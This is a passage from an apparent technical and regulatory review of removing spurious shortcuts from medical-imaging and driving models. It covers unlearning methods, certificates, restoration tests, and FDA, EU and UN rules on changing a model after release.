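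CADET can make mistakes even when the detections are correct. Guo and colleagues report that it sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, which is a real hazard. A child standing still at the kerb has no speed and does not overlap with the car's path, so ρ would be close to zero. The same goes for a school bus stopped on the far side of an undivided road with its red lights flashing, although American drivers generally have to stop for it. Some objects matter because of traffic law or what they may do next, and the formula for ρ includes neither.

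The influence score causes a further problem because it is relative. The most influential object in every frame gets an influence of 1, however little it affects the plan, so CADET will mask it if its ρ is below 0.5.

Speed is also an obstacle to using the method in a moving car. Masking takes one extra run of the planning component, but finding out what to mask takes one run per object. The audit of 81 frames took minutes on a single small graphics card, or more than a second per frame. Speed matters much less if engineers use CADET offline to find objects worth investigating. Wrongly flagging an object would then waste some of their time, whereas in the car it would hide a road user from the planner.

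### Retraining the planner instead

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, argue for building causal reasoning into a planner instead of checking it afterwards. Tang also led the work on AdaptiveAD, the two-branch planner. CausalVAD trains a version of the VAD planner from scratch, so it is not a post-hoc correction, but its results give some idea of what retraining can achieve.

The method builds on the *backdoor adjustment* from causal statistics. Suppose a planner should learn how a braking car ahead (*S*) affects the decision to slow down (*Y*), but both are more common in a certain context (*Z*), such as junctions. The adjustment computes the effect separately in each context, then averages over how common the contexts are overall:

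P(*Y* | do(*S*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) P(*Z*)

In an invented set of recordings, 20% of all moments are at junctions, but the share is 80% when a car is braking ahead and 5% when none is. With a braking car ahead, the driver slows down 90% of the time at junctions and 80% elsewhere. Without one, the driver slows down 60% of the time at junctions and 10% elsewhere. In a simple comparison, the driver slows down 88% of the time with a braking car ahead and 12.5% without one, a difference of 75.5 points. Adjusting for junctions changes these figures to 82% and 20%, a difference of 62 points, so the other 13.5 points came from the junctions.

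A real planner has no list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues approximate one. They run an existing VAD model over the training data, group its internal features into 19 typical patterns, and add modules that estimate the part of a query that these patterns can predict, then subtract it. They assume that the patterns capture the contexts that mislead the planner. Any spurious cue outside the patterns stays in the query, and the subtraction may also remove useful information.

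On nuScenes, CausalVAD had a distance error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.74 metres and 0.44% for the small version of VAD it was based on. In turns, where a planner can't just continue straight, the distance error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. But setting the speed reading to zero increased CausalVAD's error to 4.80 metres and VAD's to 6.94, which are 8.9 and 9.4 times the original errors. Retraining therefore hardly changed the relative dependence on speed, as with AdaptiveAD. In the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%, so the retrained planner still failed about four out of five tasks.

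### Cars on roadside advertisements

Neither CADET nor CausalVAD uses machine unlearning, but *approximate domain unlearning*, which Kawamura and colleagues proposed in 2025, does. Its motivating example is driving. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (Udupa, Harandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as enabling a car to recognise real vehicles without mistaking illustrated ones on roadside advertisements for them. Deleting the concept "car" would stop the model recognising real cars too, so the method tries to remove a visual style, or *domain*, across all kinds of object. The 2026 paper also suggests a medical use, in which a model would forget textbook diagrams, whose bright arrows and tidy shapes do not occur in patients' scans.

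Although the example is about driving, Udupa and colleagues experimented on collections of everyday objects in different styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches. They tested whether a vision-language model could forget a style after seeing it in only some classes. On DomainNet, one of these collections, Kawamura and colleagues' method worked fairly well when the update included examples of every class, reducing accuracy to 27.9% in the forgotten style and keeping it at 81.5% in the others. With examples from only a quarter of the classes, accuracy fell to 14.6% in the forgotten style but also to 24.5% in the others, which in a driving model would mean failing to recognise most real objects as well as cartoon cars.

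Udupa and colleagues restrict the update to weights that matter more for the forgotten style than for the others. For each weight, they compute

(F_f − F_r) / (F_f + F_r)

where F_f and F_r are the average squared gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets. They change the weight only if this ratio exceeds 0.3, which means F_f is at least about 1.9 times F_r. With a quarter of the classes, this version kept 75.0% accuracy in the other styles but still recognised 34.0% of images in the forgotten one. It also damaged knowledge outside the experiment. The original model classified 63.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the updated ones between 48.8% and 57.3%, depending on the style they had forgotten.

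The method's way of erasing a style would be risky in a car, because it pushes each image in that style towards real images of whichever other class it already resembles most. The model may then classify a drawing of a car as a real lorry or bicycle instead of ignoring it, and the vehicle being driven could still brake. Many advertisements also show photographs of cars, which a model would still recognise after forgetting every drawing. Telling a photograph on a billboard from a vehicle on the road depends on depth, position and movement, and none of the three collections tests those.

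## What theory and restoration tests show about a corrected model

Tests on a corrected model cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A mathematical guarantee could cover more. Some unlearning methods, known as *certified unlearning*, come with a proof that the changed model is statistically close to one retrained without the forget set.

### What a certificate guarantees

The guarantee is the ε and δ bound that defines approximate unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, for example, an outcome with a 10% chance under retraining has a chance of at most 11.1% under unlearning.

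Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) developed such a method for linear classifiers in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. It takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the weights close to those that retraining would give. The small remaining error can still reveal the removed data. If only one training example contains a certain input feature, retraining without that example leaves the feature's weight at zero, so even a tiny nonzero weight reveals that the example was there. The researchers therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the error.

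Most proofs of this kind assume that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which is not true of neural networks. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the assumption by fine-tuning the model on the retain set with random noise:

θ_new = θ − γ[clip(g) + λθ] + noise

Here g is the gradient on the retain set, "clip" limits its length, γ is the step size, and λ pulls the weights towards zero. No step uses the forget set, so the noise gradually blurs any remaining trace of it. The noise can also damage the model. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that test accuracy often drops sharply when this kind of unlearning begins, and that later fine-tuning can't fully recover it.

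The certificate does not limit this damage. Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one trained on the retain set and then put through the same noisy fine-tuning. If the noise were heavy enough to make both models' predictions random, the models would be indistinguishable and the certificate would still hold.

### When the retain set teaches the same shortcut

A certificate covers every property of the model, including its use of a shortcut. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, note that applying the same function to two statistically indistinguishable models leaves the results indistinguishable too. The function could be a test of whether the model's answer depends on a chest drain. It follows that

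Pr[unlearned model uses the shortcut] ≥ e^(−ε) × (Pr[retrained model uses it] − δ)

If a hospital unlearns 100 of its 5,000 X-rays of pneumothorax patients with drains, the other 4,900 still link drains to the disease. Retraining on the remaining data might therefore produce a model that uses the shortcut 99% of the time. With the values of ε and δ above, the certified model would use it at least 89% of the time. A certificate helps only where retraining would remove the shortcut, as with the red patch.

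*SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes certified unlearning of a feature, a variant closer to what a shortcut requires. The developer shuffles the feature's values between examples, which breaks its link with the label, and fine-tunes the model on the shuffled data. Shuffling is easy if the feature is a column in a table, such as the name of the hospital. If the feature is a drain in an X-ray, the developer would have to move drains between images without leaving traces that the model could learn instead.

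Even a certified model can differ from a retrained one on particular images, because the certificate concerns probabilities over many possible models. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues found that for over 7% of the forgotten images, the unlearned model still recognised slightly altered versions that the retrained model did not. They also proved that some disagreement of this kind is inevitable, but the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

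Most methods that researchers have tried on shortcuts have no certificate, so researchers have to measure how close the corrected model is to a retrained one. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 methods in six scenarios and found that even winners of unlearning competitions were inconsistent. In the scenario most like a planted shortcut, the removal of deliberately poisoned training data, success depended heavily on the type of poisoning.

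### Deletion can change which feature a model learns

Dolgova and colleagues constructed a small mathematical example in which retraining does escape a shortcut but some common unlearning methods do not. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, a shortcut *s*, and two core inputs based on random signs *z*₁ and *z*₂. If *d* is the fraction of the data to be deleted, the two groups look like this:

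| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut | Core inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 1 − *d* | *cy* | √*d* × (*z*₁, *z*₂) | *z*₁*z*₂ |
| Deleted | *d* | *cy* | √(1 − *d*) × (*z*₁, *z*₂) | −*z*₁*z*₂ |

The shortcut always gives the right answer, with a strength set by *c*. In the retained group, the label is positive when the two signs match (an XOR pattern), and in the deleted group this pattern is reversed. The deleted group is small but has larger core inputs, so the two groups' effects on the model cancel. If *d* is 5%, the retained group pulls the model towards the core pattern with a force of 0.95 × 0.05, and the deleted group pulls it the other way with a force of 0.05 × 0.95.

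The model's output is

*as* + ½(**u** · **z̃**)² − ½(**v** · **z̃**)²

where **z̃** is the pair of core inputs and training adjusts *a*, **u** and **v**. A difference of two squares can represent a product, so the model is able to learn the core pattern. The researchers measure a feature's strength by how much the model's internal response to it varies across the data.

On the full data, the model learns only the shortcut, and the strength of the core pattern stays at exactly zero. Retraining without the deleted group, however small that group is, removes the cancellation that kept the core pattern at zero, so the model starts to learn it. As training continues indefinitely, the ratio of shortcut strength to core strength tends to zero. Erasure alone therefore can't match the retrained model, because the original model never learned the core pattern. The shortcut survives retraining and keeps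 growing in absolute terms, but the core pattern eventually grows much faster.

*Random relabelling* trains the model on the forget set with labels chosen by coin toss. In this example, it leaves a shortcut-to-core ratio that tends to

(1 − *d*) / (2*d*)

This is 9.5 when *d* is 5% and 49.5 when *d* is 1%, so the shortcut dominates the model more when the deletion is smaller. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't change the limit. Training on random labels makes the model undecided about the deleted examples, which it can become by learning just enough of the core pattern to cancel the shortcut on them. On the retained examples, where the core inputs are smaller, the paper's formulas imply that the shortcut still supplies a share 1 − *d* of the output, or 95% when *d* is 5%. If the shortcut pointed the wrong way on a retained example, the model would get that example wrong.

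Gradient ascent on the forget set reaches the same balance as retraining, but it can take nearly as long. The original model is very confident and correct on the deleted examples, which makes the gradient of the usual loss tiny. At a confidence of 99.995%, the gradient is about one 20,000th of its maximum. The time needed approaches that of retraining when the shortcut is strong or the core weights start out small. This compares training time rather than computation, and a step that uses only 5% of the data takes much less computation than a step of retraining.

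The example proves that these failures are possible, but not that they are common. It has three inputs and a deliberately arranged cancellation, and its results hold only as training time goes to infinity. With *d* at 5%, *c* at 1 and core weights that start at 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that the core pattern overtakes the shortcut only after about 10⁵⁶ units of training time, while the model reaches 99% confidence on every retained example after about 100. With a much weaker shortcut and larger starting weights, the core pattern leads from the beginning. Real retraining is finite, so the model may keep a shortcut that would fade in the theorem's limit.

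### Losses that appear in later training

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real networks. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of photographs, and removed 20 of the classes with each of eight unlearning methods. Then they froze each network's internal features and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. In the table, "missing features" measures how much of what a retrained network learns has no counterpart in the unlearned network.

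| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Test accuracy | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
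| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random relabelling | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Random relabelling looked successful on the forgotten classes but lost almost 15 points on flowers. Ordinary testing would have shown some sign of a problem, since the model's test accuracy was also nearly six points too low. Representation unlearning is more worrying because it matched retraining almost perfectly on the usual measures yet lost nearly five points on flowers. Influence unlearning did well on flowers only because it had barely changed the model, which still recognised every class it was meant to forget.

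To test whether the missing features caused the losses, the researchers copied them from a retrained network into an unlearned one. With SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. The result is good evidence of the cause, but copying features isn't a practical repair because anyone who has the retrained network doesn't need the unlearned one.

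In another experiment, closer to a test of shortcuts, the researchers deleted images of sea animals against blue backgrounds and plants against green ones, which together made up 4.64% of the training data. Again, unlearned networks could do well on the usual measures and still have different features from a retrained network. But because the experiment compared them with a retrained network, it doesn't show whether any of the networks stopped using colour to tell sea animals from plants.

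### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji test more directly whether a corrected model could still use its old shortcut. Their Association Restoration Test works on the model's *features*, the list of numbers **h** that the network computes just before its last layer. It requires images labelled with both the class and the spurious attribute.

The tester first finds the direction of the shortcut within each class. For waterbirds, the tester averages the features of waterbirds on land and those of waterbirds on water separately, then takes the difference between the two averages. Part of this difference may reflect the type of bird rather than the background, so the test removes half of its component along the direction that separates the classes. The result, scaled to length one, is **u**. If the two groups overlap too much along **u**, or if either has fewer than 20 images, the test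 skips that class.

The next step amplifies what remains of the shortcut in each test image:

**h**′ = **h** + β**u**(**u** · (**h** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the average for the class and β is normally 2, which triples the image's distance from the average along **u**, so an image 1.5 units away moves to 4.5 units away. The tester then runs the model's original last layer on **h**′. If that layer does not use the direction **u**, its outputs stay the same.

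The audit covered Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA, and SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs appear mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. It compared four unlearning methods, adapted to suppress the link between attribute and class, with GroupDRO, last-layer retraining (DFR), and JTT, which gives more weight to the examples a first model got wrong.

Before any amplification, Lu and Ji trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the spurious attribute from the frozen features. Within each type of bird, a linear probe identified the background with 85.0% accuracy in the uncorrected model and 84.6% on average in the corrected ones. The figures were 77.6% and 77.4% for CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% for the dogs. The corrections had barely changed what the models encoded, which was inevitable for DFR because it replaces only the last layer.

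The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after amplification. The later figures subtract the average drop from the starting value.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
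| DFR | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| JTT | 30.3% → 23.2% | 78.5% → 51.7% | 83.0% → 71.6% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% → 8.4% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 55.8% → 10.0% |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 68.0% → 23.6% |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

On CelebA, three of the unlearning methods started slightly ahead of the model retrained on balanced data. After amplification, they lost 29 to 48 points, while the retrained model lost less than three. Judged by worst-group accuracy alone, these models would have looked equally well corrected. On Waterbirds, the unlearning methods were well behind the retrained model even before amplification.

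### How far to trust the restoration results

A fall in worst-group accuracy can be misleading by itself. The uncorrected Waterbirds model lost only 7.3 points, less than the model corrected with DFR, because its worst-group accuracy started at only 11.8%. Lu and Ji therefore also measure the share of conflicting images on which a model gives the shortcut's answer. For the uncorrected model, this share rose by 35.9 points. The share also helps to show what caused a fall in accuracy. Amplifying the direction that separates the classes lowered worst-group accuracy about as much as the real test did on two of the datasets, but hardly increased shortcut answers. Random directions barely changed worst-group accuracy.

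Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, however. With only two classes, every shortcut answer on a conflicting image is an error, so the share of such answers can't exceed the worst group's error rate. DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after amplification is 72.1%, so shortcut answers can make up at most 27.9%, but the paper's figures add up to 55.4%. The figures for JTT on SpuCoDogs are inconsistent even before amplification. These problems make it hard to say how well DFR resists restoration. The difference between balanced retraining and the unlearning methods is large enough to be more reliable.

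The results also depend on how much of the class direction is removed. On CelebA, removing all of it instead of half reduced the average fall from 32.2 points to 1.9. Full removal may discard the shortcut itself, since a shortcut works by pushing images along the direction that the last layer uses to separate classes. Alternatively, **u** may partly capture real differences in hair. If the blond men in CelebA tend to have darker hair than the blond women, amplifying the difference between them makes the men look less blond, and even a model that judged only hair would make more mistakes. This explanation is less likely for Waterbirds, because its backgrounds were pasted in.

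The test does not estimate how often a model would fail in use. The amplified features do not come from real photographs, and Lu and Ji call their setting of β a stress test. When they lowered β from 2 to 0.25 on CelebA, the average fall shrank from 32.2 points to 4.2. The tester also chooses the direction using each image's true label, which is not available when a model is used on new patients. A large fall shows that the last layer still responds to the shortcut. If the fall is small, a more complicated change to the features might still bring the shortcut back.

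The closest evidence to a medical result comes from Lu and Ji's test on skin lesions. They added date stamps to training images, more often to melanomas than to other lesions, and tested each image with and without a stamp. The model retrained on balanced data stayed largely stable. DFR, one of the more resistant methods on birds and dogs, had the largest fall in worst-group accuracy, at 31.8 points, followed by adapted SSD at 17.9. With GroupDRO and adapted NegGrad+, amplification mainly made the models mistake more stamped non-melanoma lesions for melanoma. A hospital can't assume that a method which resisted restoration on photographs will also resist it on the hospital's own images.

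Lu and Ji also tried to repair the weakness by retraining the last layer of the NegGrad+ models on both ordinary and amplified features. Amplification then did little damage. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary images rose from 38.9% to 52.8% for Waterbirds but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% for CelebA. Passing the amplification test therefore doesn't prove that a model has been corrected well, especially if the developer trained it on amplified features.

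### Whether an unused cue is harmless

A developer could reasonably argue that a model may encode a spurious cue as long as its last layer ignores it, since erasing the cue can also erase medical evidence. Lu and Ji's probes don't count against this argument, but it doesn't hold for the unlearning methods, because the restoration results show that their last layers still responded to the cue.

The reply becomes weaker once somebody trains the model further. In the simple model score = w₁*z*₁ + w₂*z*₂, let *z*₁ stand for signs of disease and *z*₂ for a drain. Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and a hospital fine-tunes the last layer on a patient with a pneumothorax, faint signs of disease (*z*₁ = 0.5) and a drain (*z*₂ = 1). The model gives this patient only a 62% probability of disease, so training raises each weight in proportion to its feature. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.019 and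 w₂ by 0.038, so the drain gains weight twice as fast as the signs of disease. Fine-tuning the last layer couldn't have this effect in a model that did not encode drains.

Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models give the same answers but have different features, a single update of their last layers can make them disagree. A difference in features that the last layer ignores stays hidden after an update only if it doesn't overlap with the features of the image used for that update. If the images are varied enough, any difference in features would be revealed by at least one possible update. The proof covers what further training could do, and fine-tuning on patients in whom drains and disease are unrelated might still leave the cue unused. A certificate that covers all of the model's weights is stronger here than a measured match between answers. Fine-tuning is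 a function applied to both models, so a certified model would stay statistically close to the retrained one after both went through the same fine-tuning.

Studies of language models provide some evidence that suppressed knowledge returns in practice. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods often train some neurons to suppress the targeted knowledge instead of removing it, and that the knowledge can resurface after further training. But knowledge that appears after further training was not necessarily there all along. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a model that had never seen the forget set but still got better at related questions after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. The same problem applies to shortcuts, since fine-tuning on biased images could teach a shortcut to any model. To show that a correction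 left something behind, a tester would have to fine-tune a model without the shortcut on the same images and see whether it picks up the shortcut more slowly than the corrected model does.

Neither Lu and Ji nor Dolgova and colleagues tested moving a model to a new hospital or city without further training. If w₂ is exactly zero, the drain stays irrelevant wherever the model is used. Real networks are rarely so simple. A last layer may appear to ignore a cue because two of its responses to the cue cancel out on the test images. For example, if one feature adds 1 to the score when a drain is present and another subtracts 1, the drain has no effect. If a scanner at another hospital weakened the second response to 0.4, every patient with a drain would score 0.6 points higher for pneumothorax. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models encoding less demographic information tended to be fairer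 at new hospitals. This is consistent with the explanation above, but it is a correlation and concerns demographics rather than drains.

Moving a driving model to a new city often involves further training as well. A developer who fine-tunes a corrected planner on recordings from that city is again training it to imitate human drivers. The planner must still encode its own speed to brake safely, so those recordings could again teach it to rely on that speed instead of its camera input.

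## What regulators and safety standards require when a model is changed

A developer that changes the weights of a model already in use must establish whether the law still treats it as the same product. In a hypothetical example, one developer finds that its pneumothorax model relies on chest drains and retrains the last layer to weaken that reliance. Another makes the same kind of change to a driving planner that relies too heavily on the car's own speed. The updates are technically similar, but in the United States the medical update probably needs a regulator's clearance before release, while the driving update needs no clearance.

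### When a changed device needs a new FDA submission

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including diagnostic software. Most imaging models reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Federal regulations require the manufacturer to submit a new 510(k) before selling a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

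The manufacturer makes the initial decision on whether a change needs a new submission, using the questions in FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes. A change normally needs no new submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification FDA last cleared. Otherwise, the manufacturer should submit if the change affects a risk of significant harm or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. If neither applies, the manufacturer records its reasons for not submitting.

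Removing a shortcut will rarely qualify as a return to specification, because the model that FDA cleared already had the shortcut. If the specification was an overall sensitivity of 84%, the model met it before the correction. Under the 2017 guidance, a manufacturer is also likely to need a new 510(k) when it changes a device to make it significantly safer or more effective, for instance to reduce a known risk. The drain correction is meant to change which patients the model finds, so it would probably need a new 510(k).

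If a manufacturer makes a correction to reduce a risk to health posed by the device, it must also report the correction to FDA within ten working days of starting it. The manufacturer uses this report to notify FDA of the fault, and the 510(k) to seek clearance for the altered model.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has allowed device manufacturers to get some changes authorised before making them, by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that this avoids a new submission for each significant modification. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. Unlike the statute, the guidance's recommendations are not binding.

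Vecchione summarises the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is the protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, including the data, the retraining procedure and the results a new version must achieve before release. The third is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

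For the pneumothorax model, the description might read "retrain the last layer once a year on new X-rays from hospitals that use the device". The protocol would specify how the manufacturer collects and labels those X-rays and which tests the new version must pass. The impact assessment would cover risks such as a model tuned to the newest scanners doing worse on old ones. If a model retrained within these limits passes the tests, the manufacturer records the results and releases it. If it fails, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

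A plan can cover the correction of a shortcut that nobody foresaw, such as a model's reliance on drains in X-rays, if it already describes the kind of change the manufacturer makes. If the plan covers retraining the last layer, the manufacturer could perhaps retrain it on new X-rays chosen so that drains and disease are less closely linked, provided the protocol allows that selection. Gradient ascent or projection would be a different procedure, so it would fall outside the plan. An entry such as "remove any spurious correlation discovered after release" would probably be too vague, because FDA recommends that modifications be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate.

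The release criteria can also block a good correction. In the hypothetical hospital test from the discussion of chest drains, the update that detected more untreated patients also slightly lowered overall sensitivity. A plan that forbade any fall in overall sensitivity would block that update but allow the other one, which detected more patients only among those who already had drains. The manufacturer could still apply for clearance of the better update. Changing the criteria in an authorised plan would generally require a new submission too.

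FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has a weaker status. FDA published it as a draft in January 2025 and lists the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to issue as resources permit, so it appears to still be a draft. It covers the whole life of a device, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* highlights its recommendations on validating performance, managing risk and mitigating bias. A manufacturer can use the draft to guess what reviewers will look for, but cannot treat it as settled FDA policy.

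### Changes under the European device rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) leaves most assessments to *notified bodies*, organisations that national authorities designate to check products. Once a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety and performance. The notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

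Many diagnostic models are in the middle risk classes, IIa and IIb, for which the notified body examines only a sample of the manufacturer's files. According to joint guidance on AI devices from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, the sample must include at least one file for each category of class IIa devices and one for each generic group of class IIb devices (MDCG, 2025). The notified body may therefore certify a manufacturer without having read the file on the model that later needs correcting. For these classes, the manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices, which leaves it more room to judge that a weight update is neither.

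The MDR uses the phrase "significant change" more narrowly, for devices still on sale under certificates from the older European directives. These devices may stay on the market for a transitional period only if their design and purpose do not change significantly. Official guidance treats a change of algorithm as significant, but developers could argue about whether new weights in the same network amount to a new algorithm. If new weights do count, a developer would need a full MDR certificate before correcting the shortcut in one of these devices.

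As in the United States, a correction can also trigger a safety report. A manufacturer that changes a device already in use to reduce the risk of a serious incident must report this *field safety corrective action* to the national authority.

### Which AI Act date applies to devices

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. A diagnostic model is high-risk if a notified body must assess it and it is a medical device or a safety component of one. The Medical Device Coordination Group's table of high-risk devices includes classes IIa, IIb and III. It leaves out most class I devices and any device that a hospital makes for its own use under the Medical Device Regulation's in-house exemption.

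These duties were due to begin for devices in August 2027, a date that guidance from 2025 still gives. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since moved it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, this amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for recruitment
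- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or belong to, a regulated product listed in Annex I

Medical devices are in Annex I, so the high-risk rules apply to them from 2 August 2028. If a device also fits a use in Annex III, MDCG considers that Annex I prevails. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which the high-risk rules apply directly, but left medical devices there. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade body, MedTech Europe, objects to this difference in treatment.

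Both the AI Act and the medical device rules will apply to high-risk devices from August 2028, unless the Commission or the legislators change this. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection. It has also proposed revising the MDR, which, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), would make the device rules the primary framework.

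### Substantial modification

Once the duties apply, *Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* is a little broader, since it covers any change that *may* affect compliance. The high-risk requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a weight update that changes sensitivity for some patient groups could easily qualify under either wording.

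There is an exception for planned changes, but its scope is uncertain. Article 43 limits it to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and only if the provider described the changes beforehand and had them assessed. A frozen model that engineers correct once does not continue to learn in the ordinary sense. However, the Act's definition excludes foreseen and planned changes without that limit, as does the law firm King & Spalding's account of MDCG's answers. This broader reading is more sensible, because otherwise a model that updates itself every night could qualify for the exception while one that engineers correct under supervision could not. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on either reading before they appear.

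A manufacturer also has to apply the AI Act and MDR tests separately. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* notes that a substantial modification under one law is not automatically a significant or substantial change under the other. The two laws do treat planned changes similarly. RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI* reports that changes assessed at the start should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. There is no European guidance yet on writing plans for these changes, but MDCG expects to base it on work by an international forum of device regulators.

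Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that bought the pneumothorax model and fine-tuned it to remove the shortcut could therefore be responsible for the new assessment.

### A reason to leave a shortcut alone

The new dates come with a grace period that could discourage corrections. A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that device afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after that date.

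Suppose two manufacturers sell similar pneumothorax models in 2027, and both learn in September 2028 that their models rely on chest drains. The first corrects its model. If the correction counts as a significant design change, the model must meet every high-risk requirement, including a conformity assessment. The second manufacturer leaves its model unchanged, so it stays exempt. The MDR still obliges both to deal with known risks, so doing nothing may be unlawful, but the AI Act adds to the cost of correcting the model. A correction made in July 2028 would not have this effect. The Omnibus also sets a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

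Another part of the Omnibus should make corrections easier. Group-based methods require data on which patients belong to which group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data, including on health and ethnicity. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. It covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety, as well as those likely to lead to discrimination. On a natural reading, this includes a model's tendency to overlook patients without drains, although having no drain is not a protected characteristic.

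### Software updates under the UN vehicle rules

European countries, Japan and many others require approval of each type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, largely under shared United Nations regulations. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars. Vehicle law is in the part of Annex I where, according to the Omnibus, sectoral rules will eventually include corresponding requirements.

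UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs vehicle software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified *software update management system*, a set of procedures for identifying, assessing, recording and safely installing updates. Before each update, it must establish whether the new software affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If so, it must notify the authority that approved the vehicle, which may accept the change on the basis of documents alone or demand further tests. If not, the manufacturer records its assessment and releases the update. The regulation covers how updates are handled and does not provide a way to measure whether a planner drives better after one.

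New rules for automated driving go further. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes rules based on a safety management system and a *safety case*. A safety case is the car industry's name for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

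The rules do not yet bind manufacturers, although these reports could give that impression. The forum approved two texts. One is a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, open to countries with different systems, including the United States. It has no effect in a country until that country puts it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists what it would require: a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation and on tracks and real roads, and monitoring after release.

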